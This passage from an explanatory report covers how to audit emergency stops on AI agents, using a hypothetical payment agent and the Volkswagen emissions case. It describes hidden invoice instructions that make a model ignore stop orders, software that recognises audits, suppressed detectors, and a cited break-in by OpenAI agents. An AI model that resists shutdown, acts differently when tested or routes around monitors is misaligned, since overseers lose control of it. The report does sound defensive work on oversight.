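A "stopped" flag that blocks new credentials until a named person clears it would be enough, provided the supervisor, the schedules and the backup data centre all enforce it. Removing the identity of all 2,000 copies after every stop would be excessive, since many stops will be false alarms. The limit of zero payments in 72 hours is meant to cover several nightly jobs and at least one server restart. The copies would normally make 300,000 payments in that time, so zero payments would be unlikely to occur by chance. The 72 hours still wouldn't cover a job that runs only at the end of the month, which an auditor would have to find in the schedule.

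#### Independence from the model's cooperation

Suppose the red button sends every copy a message to stop, and the model obeys 99% of the time. Out of 2,000 copies, 20 would keep running and make 1,000 payments a day. Better training might reduce that number, but a fraudster could also hide an instruction in an invoice so that the model ignores such messages, which is why the stop has to work whatever the model outputs.

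One way to achieve this is to make every action pass through a gate before it takes effect, as Khan's remedy does. Khan's gate blocked all the late and repeated actions from the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. That result holds only if no action can go around the gate. The agent could use the second set of bank credentials to do so, unless the bank refused payments that hadn't come through the gate.

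A stop can be independent of the model but still depend on the developer. A developer that runs the gate can switch it off or raise its limits. An auditor should report independence from the model and from the developer separately, and name at least one stop that would still work without cooperation from either. For the payment agent, that stop is the customer's own instruction to the bank.

### Technical standards for AI systems

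The document closest to these requirements is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a technical specification published in April 2024. It covers how a person or another outside controller can observe an AI system, intervene and take over. Designers following it identify the points at which control can be transferred and consider what might go wrong during the transfer. It also sets requirements for AI systems in general and for those that keep learning in use, defines levels of controllability, and describes how to test them.

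TS 8200 isn't limited to physical machines, so it can cover an agent made only of software. But it is a general framework rather than a standard for emergency stops. Its introduction says that an intervention should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time and with minimal interruption to the system. An auditor would need a specific time limit, such as five seconds, and an emergency stop has to interrupt the system even when the interruption isn't minimal.

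ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, January 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The payment agent's detector would belong to the first group if it used an AI model, and its red button resembles the second. The red button comparison is useful because a conventional safety function doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the report is written for electrical and programmable equipment, and it contains guidance, not requirements, as the testing company Nemko explains.

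Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to supply requirements. The series has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO and IEC registered the project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026.

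According to the British standards body BSI, the planned scope of TS 22440 covers the same three uses of AI as the earlier report, plus general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. It refers to "a system using AI technology", which could include a software agent, whereas the earlier report refers to equipment. But the series is still aimed at safety-related systems, and a wrong payment doesn't injure anybody. The developer of a payment agent could use the series' methods but would have difficulty claiming that they were written for such a product.

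The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, in July 2024. It sets out procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and for improving a system that does badly. Its stated scope doesn't exclude software-only agents, and the scale could help an auditor report more than a pass or a fail.

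However, an emergency stop has to do more than fail safely. The payment agent fails safely if it stops making payments whenever it loses its connection to the database, and it can do this even if the developer has disconnected the red button. An auditor using IEEE 7009 would need to treat the button as a separate function, with its own limits for all five requirements.

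## What testing a stop can and cannot show

Firms that trade by algorithm already have to test a stop for software that acts on its own. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British version of a European rule, requires them to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, an ability known in the rule as "kill functionality". Every year, they must test whether their controls, including this one, can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

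However, the firm runs these tests itself, and they must not affect its live systems. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms and found that some had tested too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. The published findings include no results for the kill function, so the rule is more useful as a model for choosing test conditions than as evidence that such stops work.

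### An audit test, step by step

The auditor first writes down a claim that a test could contradict. For the payment agent's red button, the claim might be that five seconds after a single press, at any hour, no credential on the bank's list can move money, and that payments don't resume until a named person resets the stop. The detector needs a separate claim, based on the conditions the developer has stated for it. The auditor also records the software version and settings, because the results apply only to those.

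An auditor should test the stop in conditions like those in which somebody would need it, such as during an overnight batch, in the busiest hour of the month, or just after an update. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* explains that engineers in process plants base a test on the known dangerous failures of each component. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer also has to test for every way the developer could suppress the stop.

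The auditor then triggers the stop the way a clerk would. If the developer offers a special command that sends the halt order straight to the copies, using it would skip the dashboard and the service behind it, either of which could be disconnected. To trigger the detector, the auditor can send an invoice from an invented supplier, change the supplier's account number and wait for the agent to pay. According to Operations Engineer, an engineering publication, testing the parts of a plant's safety system in isolation isn't enough, although operating constraints mean that full end-to-end tests may rarely be possible.

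The bank's records show how long the stop took and which credentials it affected. The auditor also looks for anything still running, such as queued messages, scheduled payments and helper agents. After the waiting period, the auditor resets the stop, confirms that the reset alone starts nothing, restarts the copies and checks that no supplier gets paid twice.

The auditor has to repeat the test after software changes. The trading rule requires new tests after substantial changes, and a record of what each material change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. For an emergency stop, "substantial" is a poor criterion because a developer can suppress a detector by editing one number. A full test after every small edit would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise is to run the full test for each major release, and to press the stop a few times and compare all the settings after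 every other change.

### Drills, planted hazards, injected faults and code review

In a live drill, somebody presses the red button while the agent is paying real suppliers. No other method tests the whole chain, including the bank. But a drill that interrupts payments for ten minutes delays about 700 of them. Some trading firms send small pilot trades to the live market to see how a new algorithm behaves, and an auditor could similarly test the stop on 20 copies of the agent that pay one cent at a time into the auditor's own account. This smaller test wouldn't show whether one press reaches all 2,000 copies, so the auditor also needs at least one full drill.

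An auditor can test the detector without a real loss by simulating a hazard, such as planting a fraudulent invoice. The planted cases have to be as subtle as real fraud, or the test won't reveal a raised threshold. In the earlier example, 30 realistic planted frauds would cause about 27 halts before the threshold was raised to 0.99 and about six afterward, so even a small test would expose the change. Smaller shortfalls require much larger tests. The auditor needs about 250 planted frauds to distinguish a catch rate of 85% from a promised 90%, if a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 20% chance of missing the shortfall are acceptable.

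Auditors can also break something on purpose, which is called fault injection. They might disconnect the monitor and see whether the copies halt, raise an alarm or keep making payments. With a senior manager's consent, they could also raise the threshold on one test copy and time how long the company takes to notice. A company that misses this change would probably also miss one made by a rogue employee. Noticing it is weaker evidence that the company would report a change its own managers had ordered.

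Reading the code and settings can reveal suppression that tests would rarely trigger. Suppose one line of code disables the red button for eight hours on the last night of each month. A press at a random time has about a 1% chance of falling in those hours, but a competent reader might find the line in an afternoon. However, the reader could misunderstand the code or read a version that isn't in use. If the detector is an AI model, it has no readable rule for what counts as suspicious, so the auditor has to rely on planted frauds.

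### How many clean tests are enough

If a stop fails on a share p of presses, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n tests succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 tests, that value is close to 3/n. Twenty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

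The table gives the number of tests without a failure needed to show that a stop meets each safety integrity level, and the total time they would take if each were a ten-minute live drill.

| Level | Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Payments delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% or more | 29 | 20,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1% or more | 299 | 208,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 2.1 million |
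| SIL 4 | 0.01% or more | 29,956 | 21 million |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed. An auditor who planned to allow for one failure would need 473 tests to show a failure rate below 1%. Running more tests after a failure until the figures look better would invalidate the calculation. If the failure has a known cause and the developer fixes it, the auditor has a new version to test and should start the count again from zero.

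The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which is a poor assumption for software. A worn valve may stick on one occasion and not the next, but the same code in the same situation usually gives the same result. Pressing the button 299 times on one quiet afternoon is therefore closer to running one test than 299. The 1% figure holds only if the auditor draws the test conditions at random from the situations in which a clerk might need the button.

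Random sampling can also show whether the stop works on every copy. Suppose the developer has disabled it on 20 of the 2,000 copies (1%). An auditor who checks 50 random copies has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 20. A 95% chance takes about 300 checks, or about 280 if the auditor never checks the same copy twice. If the developer has disabled the stop on only one copy, the auditor has to check 1,900 copies for the same 95% chance. It then makes more sense to compare the settings of all 2,000 automatically, as long as the auditor, not the developer, controls the program that reads them.

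### When the developer chooses the sample or knows the date

If the developer picks the 50 copies, the chance of finding a disabled stop drops from 40% to zero, because the developer can pick all 50 from the 1,980 intact copies. Choosing at random doesn't help if the auditor sends the list ahead, because the developer can repair any disabled copies on it before the test. A random sample of 50 contains 0.5 disabled copies on average, so the developer usually has none to repair and rarely more than one or two.

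The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a list that the developer doesn't control. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers investigated what OpenAI's agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board, and revised their report significantly. To check that the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

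OpenAI also supplied the record of the message board, so this check wasn't fully independent. An auditor of the payment agent can do better by picking 100 payments at random from the bank's records and looking for each in the monitor's log. If all 100 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of payments bypassed the monitor or are missing from its log.

A developer that knows the test date can enable every stop for that day and disable them afterward, so even 299 clean tests would show only that the stops worked that day. Testing at regular hours has a similar weakness. If the detector is off for eight hours every night, an auditor who tests only during the day will never find out, but eight tests at random hours have a 96% chance of including at least one when it is off.

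Drug inspections show how hard it is to keep a date secret. In 2013, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration's office in India proposed making every inspection there unannounced or at short notice, because companies were committing fraud and some investigators were compromised. *You'll never look at a pill bottle the same way again* (Chemjobber, 2019) quotes the journalist Katherine Eban's account of what followed. In January 2014, two inspectors planned an unannounced Monday visit to a plant but went a day early because they feared that its officials had heard about it.

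An auditor can estimate how much leaks weaken surprise visits. If a visit has a 95% chance of finding a disabled stop when the date stays secret, and half of all dates leak, the chance falls to about 47%. Four such visits raise it to 92% if the leaks are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same person in the auditor's office warned the developer every time.

The evidence on whether surprise helps is mixed. When the FDA expanded unannounced foreign inspections in 2025, it argued that they would help expose companies that falsify records. It also said its inspectors had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign plants as at American ones, even though the foreign plants got advance warning. But this compares different plants, so it doesn't measure the effect of surprise. *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program*, a report from the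 US Congress's audit office (GAO), had recommended that the agency use leading practices in designing its pilot of unannounced inspections.

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a better-controlled study, which randomly assigned Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. It found no difference in how well the two groups met performance indicators.

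This result may not apply to an emergency stop, because a hospital can't easily change its staff's habits in the weeks before a visit, while a developer can restore a setting in seconds. For the same reason, even short notice gives a software developer too much warning. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* gives 48 hours as an example of short notice for hospitals, and the payment agent's developer could turn the detector back on well within that time.

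Unannounced tests of software need permission in advance, which the contract could give by letting the auditor run a set number of tests a year, on copies and at times that the auditor picks with a random number generator. The bank's clerks could also press the stop button at random times, since it is on their own dashboard, and the bank could send the results straight to the auditor.

### What the auditor needs to see

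Research on AI audits usually distinguishes black-box access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps with different tasks. In one experiment, a simulated developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor was a small neural network that had to detect these false answers from 1,500 simple AI models. Access to the models' internal layers was decisive for this task. When the task was to estimate bias, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access.

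The experiment supports looking inside a system whose developer may falsify the evidence, but those models were far simpler than an AI agent. For an emergency stop, looking inside mostly means checking ordinary code, settings and credentials, because most of what could disable the stop is there. Brundage and colleagues call access to source code, documentation and logs "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts logs, records of tool use and the settings of the surrounding program under "grey-box" access. With either kind of access, an auditor can read the detector's threshold without seeing the model's weights, so a developer that wants to keep the weights secret has less reason to refuse.

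| Access | Suppression it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside use only | A missing detector; a long delay; an email to a clerk in place of a halt | A stop that is off at untested hours; a raised threshold, if the test cases are blatant |
| Settings and logs | A raised threshold; a silenced alert; operating modes with the detector off | Exceptions written into the code; log entries that the developer has altered |
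| Source code | Built-in delays and exceptions; a second route to the bank | Settings stored elsewhere; code that differs from the version in use |
| Staff interviews | Unwritten instructions; who asked for a change, and why | Anything that staff don't know or won't mention |

The auditor needs to combine logs, settings and interviews. For example, logs might show a sudden drop in halts, the settings might show a new threshold, and an interview might reveal that a sales manager had asked for the change. The auditor should interview engineers separately, including those on call at night, and ask about specific changes.

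Outsiders rarely get this much access. Brundage and colleagues report that third-party access is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. According to *AI Forensics*, an outside regulator typically has only black-box access, while a company that deploys another firm's model typically has grey-box access. If the payment agent's customer runs the agent on its own servers, the customer may therefore be able to see a suppressed stop that a regulator can't. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody has complete visibility, because internal teams have the deepest technical access but outside users often see behavior that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

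The Hugging Face investigation was unusually open in some respects. Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had six days on OpenAI's premises and seven agreed questions, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. They couldn't directly access data on OpenAI's infrastructure or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, an auditor of the payment agent could study records of past halts but couldn't trigger the emergency stop.

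*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access with minimal information might be suitable when a developer releases a minor update. This may be sensible for testing a model's capabilities, which is the paper's subject, but it would be a bad rule for testing an emergency stop, because a minor update is enough to disable the stop.

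### Hazards that nobody can stage

Some failures stay hidden even when the developer cooperates fully. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why routine tests in chemical plants miss them. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Engineers can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without endangering workers. A test may also be too weak, for instance when a backup part hides the failure of the main one.

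These gaps can lower a device's safety rating. The shut-off valve described earlier, which seizes once in 100 years and gets a perfect test every year, has a 0.5% probability of failure on demand. If the yearly test reveals only 80% of failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the probability rises to 0.01 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5), or 1.4%, and the valve drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

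For the payment agent, the hardest hazard to stage is the fault described earlier that drives every copy to the bank's limit, for a total of 333 payments a second. A bank is unlikely to let an auditor send it that many real payments to test the stop. The trading rule requires testing at twice the peak, but if the busiest second of the past six months had three payments, that would test the stop at only six a second.

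The auditor can test the stop at hundreds of payments a second with a simulated bank and use the real bank for small drills. Both tests should run the same halt service with the same settings, or a developer could keep a different version for each. These tests still won't show how quickly the real bank acts on 2,000 revocations while payments are arriving at the full rate. The auditor's report should therefore give the highest rate tested at the real bank, the software version, the dates, and the number of presses that the auditor chose at random.

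## Whether the audited system is the one in use

A certificate covers one version of a system, tested under particular conditions. The payment agent's certificate might cover version 4.2, with the detector's threshold at 0.5, on a day when one press of the stop cut off all 2,000 copies within five seconds. A week later, the developer could release version 4.3 without the stop, or keep version 4.2 and change one setting remotely. It could also have written version 4.2 so that the stop works only when the program recognises a test. In that case, the auditor and the customers would have identical software, so comparing versions would not reveal the problem.

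Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests. It later updated customers' cars to make the software better at recognising the tests.

### How the cars recognised a test

In 2006, Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to take full effect. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to a statement of facts with the U.S. Department of Justice. According to that statement, supervisors realised they couldn't build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so engineers working under them wrote software to cheat the tests.

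The emissions tests were easy to recognise. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by its Office of Inspector General, explains that a car being tested drives on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main schedule lasts about half an hour, and the regulations set it out in full. When Volkswagen's software detected one of these schedules, it ran the emission controls in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise it weakened them, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the NOx limit.

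The larger engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi designed, used less of the urea solution that removes NOx on the road than in tests. This allowed a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. A developer troubled by false stops has a similar reason to cheat, because in both cases full protection makes the product less convenient.

Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

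In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen cars on the road. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start each car in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers. A supervisor approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the function in new cars and later added it to existing ones during maintenance, telling customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

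Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with cheating software in the United States. The worldwide figure was reportedly 11 million (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

### Measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) report the tests in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove five routes in California, on highways, in cities and in the hills. They had checked all the cars for fault codes and found none. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

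| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Cold engines couldn't explain the difference, because the engines were already warm in the road tests, and warm engines usually emit less.

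The results depended heavily on the route. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Researchers who had tested it only under those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

The project was cheap. In slides for a 2016 conference, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

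### Why certification missed it

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for not having caught Volkswagen earlier. Diesels were a very small share of cars, so they hadn't seemed to merit special scrutiny. Volkswagen hadn't declared the software, although the law required it to. And the EPA had relied on its standard tests, which the software was designed to recognise. Outside experts also told the inspector general that they had expected the penalties and the risk to a company's reputation to deter fraud.

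The EPA had some warning that manufacturers might cheat. US law prohibits "defeat devices", which ICCT (2016) describes as devices that make emission controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions, such as devices that protect the engine. Unlike the machinery standards, this law uses "defeat" for something the manufacturer does. In a 1974 case, Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. After cases against Ford and Honda in 1998, the EPA told manufacturers to declare and justify every device that alters the emission controls, but this gave little protection against a manufacturer willing to lie.

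The road measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the company concealed the cause for another 17 months. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions, while Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered repairs that it knew didn't address the cause. In March 2015, CARB approved the larger engine for the 2016 model year, one day after Audi employees had assured it that this engine didn't have the same problem. The regulators eventually threatened to withhold certificates for the other 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told CARB that the cars behaved differently on rollers than on the road.

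Later that year, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It now varies the standard tests, adds new ones and measures emissions on the road. In January 2017, it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in Jeep and Ram diesels. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded in 2018 that the new tests were effective, though no set of controls can guarantee that the EPA will catch every fraud.

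### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A payment agent's software could detect an audit much as Volkswagen's software detected that a car was on test rollers. The signs might be a new supplier, payments that are all one cent, or a receiving account in the auditor's name. The developer can also change the agent after the audit, and customers are as unlikely to examine an update as car owners were.

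But the agent's emergency stop is harder to check than Volkswagen's cars were. The university could test the cars without the company's permission, but if the agent runs on the developer's servers, outsiders can't take a copy away and test it. Any drive also produces evidence, because a car emits gases whenever its engine is running. A suppressed stop looks normal until somebody needs it, so the closest equivalent of the road test is a live drill. The developer can also switch the stop back on by hand for a test, whereas Volkswagen needed software to recognise tests because it couldn't adjust each car whenever a regulator tested one.

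The agent is easier to check in one respect. The bank already keeps an exact record of every payment, so a customer doesn't need portable instruments to find out whether payments stopped.

### Fingerprints of the approved version

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, which is often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The auditor computes the hash of the software and settings that passed the test and prints it in the certificate. Anyone with access to the system in use can then compute its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate.

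The hash has to cover everything that could disable the stop, including the program, the threshold, the rules for overnight batches and, if the detector is an AI model, the model's weights. But a single hash for the whole agent would change even when the developer changed a dashboard colour, and the auditor would soon ignore mismatches. So the developer should keep the stop in a small separate program, whose hash changes only when somebody changes the stop.

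A dishonest developer could leave something out of the hash, for example by having the program fetch its threshold from a server each morning. If the developer computes the hash itself, it can also report the approved hash no matter what software it is running. A hash doesn't help if the approved version already contains the cheat. Volkswagen's original software was in the cars that passed the tests, so its hash would have matched on the road. The steering-wheel update would have changed the hash, but Volkswagen would presumably have explained the change as part of the improvement.

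### Signed changes

Digital signatures let the stop's program refuse new settings that the right people haven't approved. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code for one settings file, and the program checks the code with a matching public key. If somebody alters the file after signing, the check fails. When only the developer has a secret key, this protects the stop from intruders but not from the developer, so the program should require a second signature from the customer or the auditor.

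The developer could still get the second signature by misdescribing the change, as Volkswagen did with its update. The developer could also reuse an old file that both parties had signed, such as the settings for a weekend bypass. Numbering the files and giving each bypass an expiry date prevents this. The developer could also remove the signature check from the program, but this would change the program's hash.

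### Logs that reveal tampering

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the developer alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 breaks the match with entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. The developer could recompute the whole chain, so somebody else has to hold a recent hash. If the program sends the latest hash to the customer every minute, the customer can detect changes to any entry more than a minute old. The developer doesn't have to reveal the entries until an auditor asks for them.

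Volkswagen's case suggests why copies kept outside the company matter. When the company was about to order its staff to preserve documents, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of them. Volkswagen later recovered many, but an auditor shouldn't have to depend on a company recovering deleted records.

Such a log can't show that its entries are true or complete. A dishonest developer could change the threshold in a way that bypasses the log, or record the change as "routine maintenance". It could also keep two logs and send hashes from one to the customer and hashes from the other to the auditor. The customer and the auditor can detect this by comparing the hashes they received.

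### Attestation by hardware

Attestation makes it harder for the developer to lie about which software is running. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The process has four steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads it into the enclave.
2. The customer sends a random number and asks for proof of what is running.
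3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash and the random number, using a key that the developer can't extract.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on the certificate.

The random number stops the developer from reusing an old statement. The hardware produces the signature, so the developer can't substitute a different hash.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to demonstrating an attested stop. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's actions or answers and can block them. The researchers put a guardrail inside a public program and ran it in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. All the agent's inputs and outputs had to pass through the public program. The developer's agent loaded afterwards and stayed secret. Users could ask for proof that the stated guardrail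 had run on a particular response.

The researchers then simulated cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, altered 100 proofs and altered 100 responses, and the check detected every change. These attacks tested whether the system worked as designed, but the researchers did not try to break the hardware.

Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than without the enclave. Each proof took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.005 seconds to verify. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but this was $0.192 an hour (roughly $140 a month) compared with about $0.01 an hour (roughly $8 a month). Only the stop needs to run in an enclave, and the payment agent's 2,000 copies together make just over one payment a second, so a few servers, costing several hundred dollars a month in total, might be enough. Giving each copy its own server would cost about $280,000 a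 month.

Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran doesn't prove safety. One guardrail they used caught only 54% of unsafe content. A developer could study the public code to find inputs that get past the guardrail, or exploit a flaw in the program that lets the agent take control from inside the enclave. The AI models in the experiment ran on outside services, and the proof covered only the program that called them, so users had to trust the services to return genuine answers. If the payment agent's detector ran this way on the developer's own service, the developer could make it score every payment as harmless without affecting the proof.

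Running the AI model inside the enclave would close this gap but would cost more. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small language model. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted material to the enclave, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the auditor's tests and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the model's hash and runs it only if the hash matches the audited one.

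| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, similar computing power, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave took about 48 times as long as the graphics processor per token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the comparison between the ordinary processor without an enclave and the graphics processor. A detector that wrote ten tokens about each payment would take more than five seconds per payment in this enclave. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it in, and it answered 51.4% of the questions in one test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. They expect that enclaves on graphics processors could reduce the slowdown to about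 five times, but they didn't build one.

Schnabl and colleagues also point out that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, and they cite several known attacks on enclaves. This is a particular problem if the AI developer also makes the hardware or runs the cloud service. Running the audit on hardware from several vendors would let each party choose which proof to believe, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the secrets.

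Neither experiment tested an emergency stop. A dishonest developer could run an approved stop in an enclave, where it would pass every check, and use a second set of bank credentials to send the real payments around it. To prevent this, the bank should reject any payment not signed with a key that exists only inside the enclave.

### A heartbeat for the stop

A heartbeat is a signal that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. The simplest kind, a message every minute from the halt service, would show only that something is sending messages. The messages would continue even if the service were disconnected from the bank.

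A more useful heartbeat tests the whole path. Every hour, the customer's computer could order a halt for one copy through the same service as the red button, ask the bank whether that copy's credential still works, and then reset the copy. If the bank reports that the credential is still valid, or no answer arrives, the bank blocks all the agent's payments until somebody investigates. The customer has to give the bank this instruction in advance, because a developer that could cancel the block could also ignore a failed heartbeat.

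The customer should choose the copy at random, so that the developer can't keep the stop working for one copy alone. At one check an hour, the customer would run about 2,000 checks in 83 days, roughly as many as the agent has copies. A developer could still write the service so that it halts single copies but ignores an order to halt all 2,000, and only a full drill would reveal that. These checks also don't test the detector, which still has to be tested with planted frauds.

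### A setting changed on day 30

Suppose the payment agent passes its audit on day 0. On day 30, just after the auditor's monthly check, the developer changes one setting in the program that revokes credentials, from "live" to "simulate". When a clerk presses the red button, the dashboard shows 2,000 halted copies, but the bank receives no instruction and the payments continue. The detector's halts fail too, because they use the same program.

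The table shows the longest time each remedy would take to reveal the change. The last column gives the chance that the company needs the red button before then, assuming it needs the button twice a year on average, at random times.

| Remedy | When it reveals the change | Chance that an emergency comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit only | Day 365, unless the developer restores the setting first | 84% |
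| Monthly comparison of hashes | Day 60 | 15% |
| Hourly attestation that covers the settings | Within an hour | 1 in 4,400 |
| Hourly attestation of the program alone | Never | – |
| Log that alerts the customer to changes every minute | Within a minute | 1 in 260,000 |
| Settings that need the customer's signature | At once, because the program rejects the change | None |
| Heartbeat that reports only that the service is running | Never | – |
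| Hourly heartbeat that revokes a real credential | Within an hour | 1 in 4,400 |

Attestation can miss a change to a program's settings because the hardware computes the hash when the program loads. If the program reads its settings later from an outside file, the developer can edit that file without changing the hash. The hash has to cover the settings, so that changing them means restarting the program with a new hash.

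Requiring the customer's signature works best here because it prevents the change. The customer should also keep the hourly heartbeat, in case the developer finds a way around the signature. For example, the approved program might contain a hidden instruction to start simulating halts on day 30. No setting would change, so the hashes would match, the log would contain nothing unusual and the attestation would be valid. The heartbeat would fail within an hour, unless the instruction left single-copy halts working.

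The customer must also decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Many failures will have innocent causes, such as an update that somebody forgot to submit for approval, but the developer will have an explanation ready whether or not the cause is innocent. Volkswagen's explanations kept its cars on sale for more than a year after the road measurements. The contract should therefore let the bank keep the agent's payments blocked until the auditor has pressed the red button and seen them stop.

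## Who audits, and how auditors stay independent

The tests described so far depend on an auditor willing to report that a stop doesn't work. If the payment agent's developer chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to rehire it next year, the auditor has a reason to accept a weak explanation for a failed test, however good the test methods are.

### Four ways to examine a stop

In a self-declaration, the developer states that its stop works. This is cheap, and an honest declaration is well informed because the developer knows its system better than anyone else does. The US road safety regulator relied on voluntary self-assessments for self-driving cars at the time of the Tempe crash. But a developer that has suppressed a stop can easily sign a declaration that it works.

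A developer can also buy an audit from an outside firm. The firm's staff may press the red button and read the settings, but the developer sets the scope. It could ask them to test the button but not the detector. Unless a law or contract requires disclosure, the developer can keep a bad report to itself.

In accredited certification, a separate accreditation body checks the firm that issues the certificates. The developer still chooses and pays that firm.

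Finally, the state can inspect. A developer can't dismiss a state inspector, who may also have legal power to demand records. The European Union has a version of this for AI models. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the European Commission to a risk from a general-purpose model, which can lead to a formal investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). State inspectors also miss violations, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with Volkswagen.

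| Type | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | How a dishonest developer could still get a good result |
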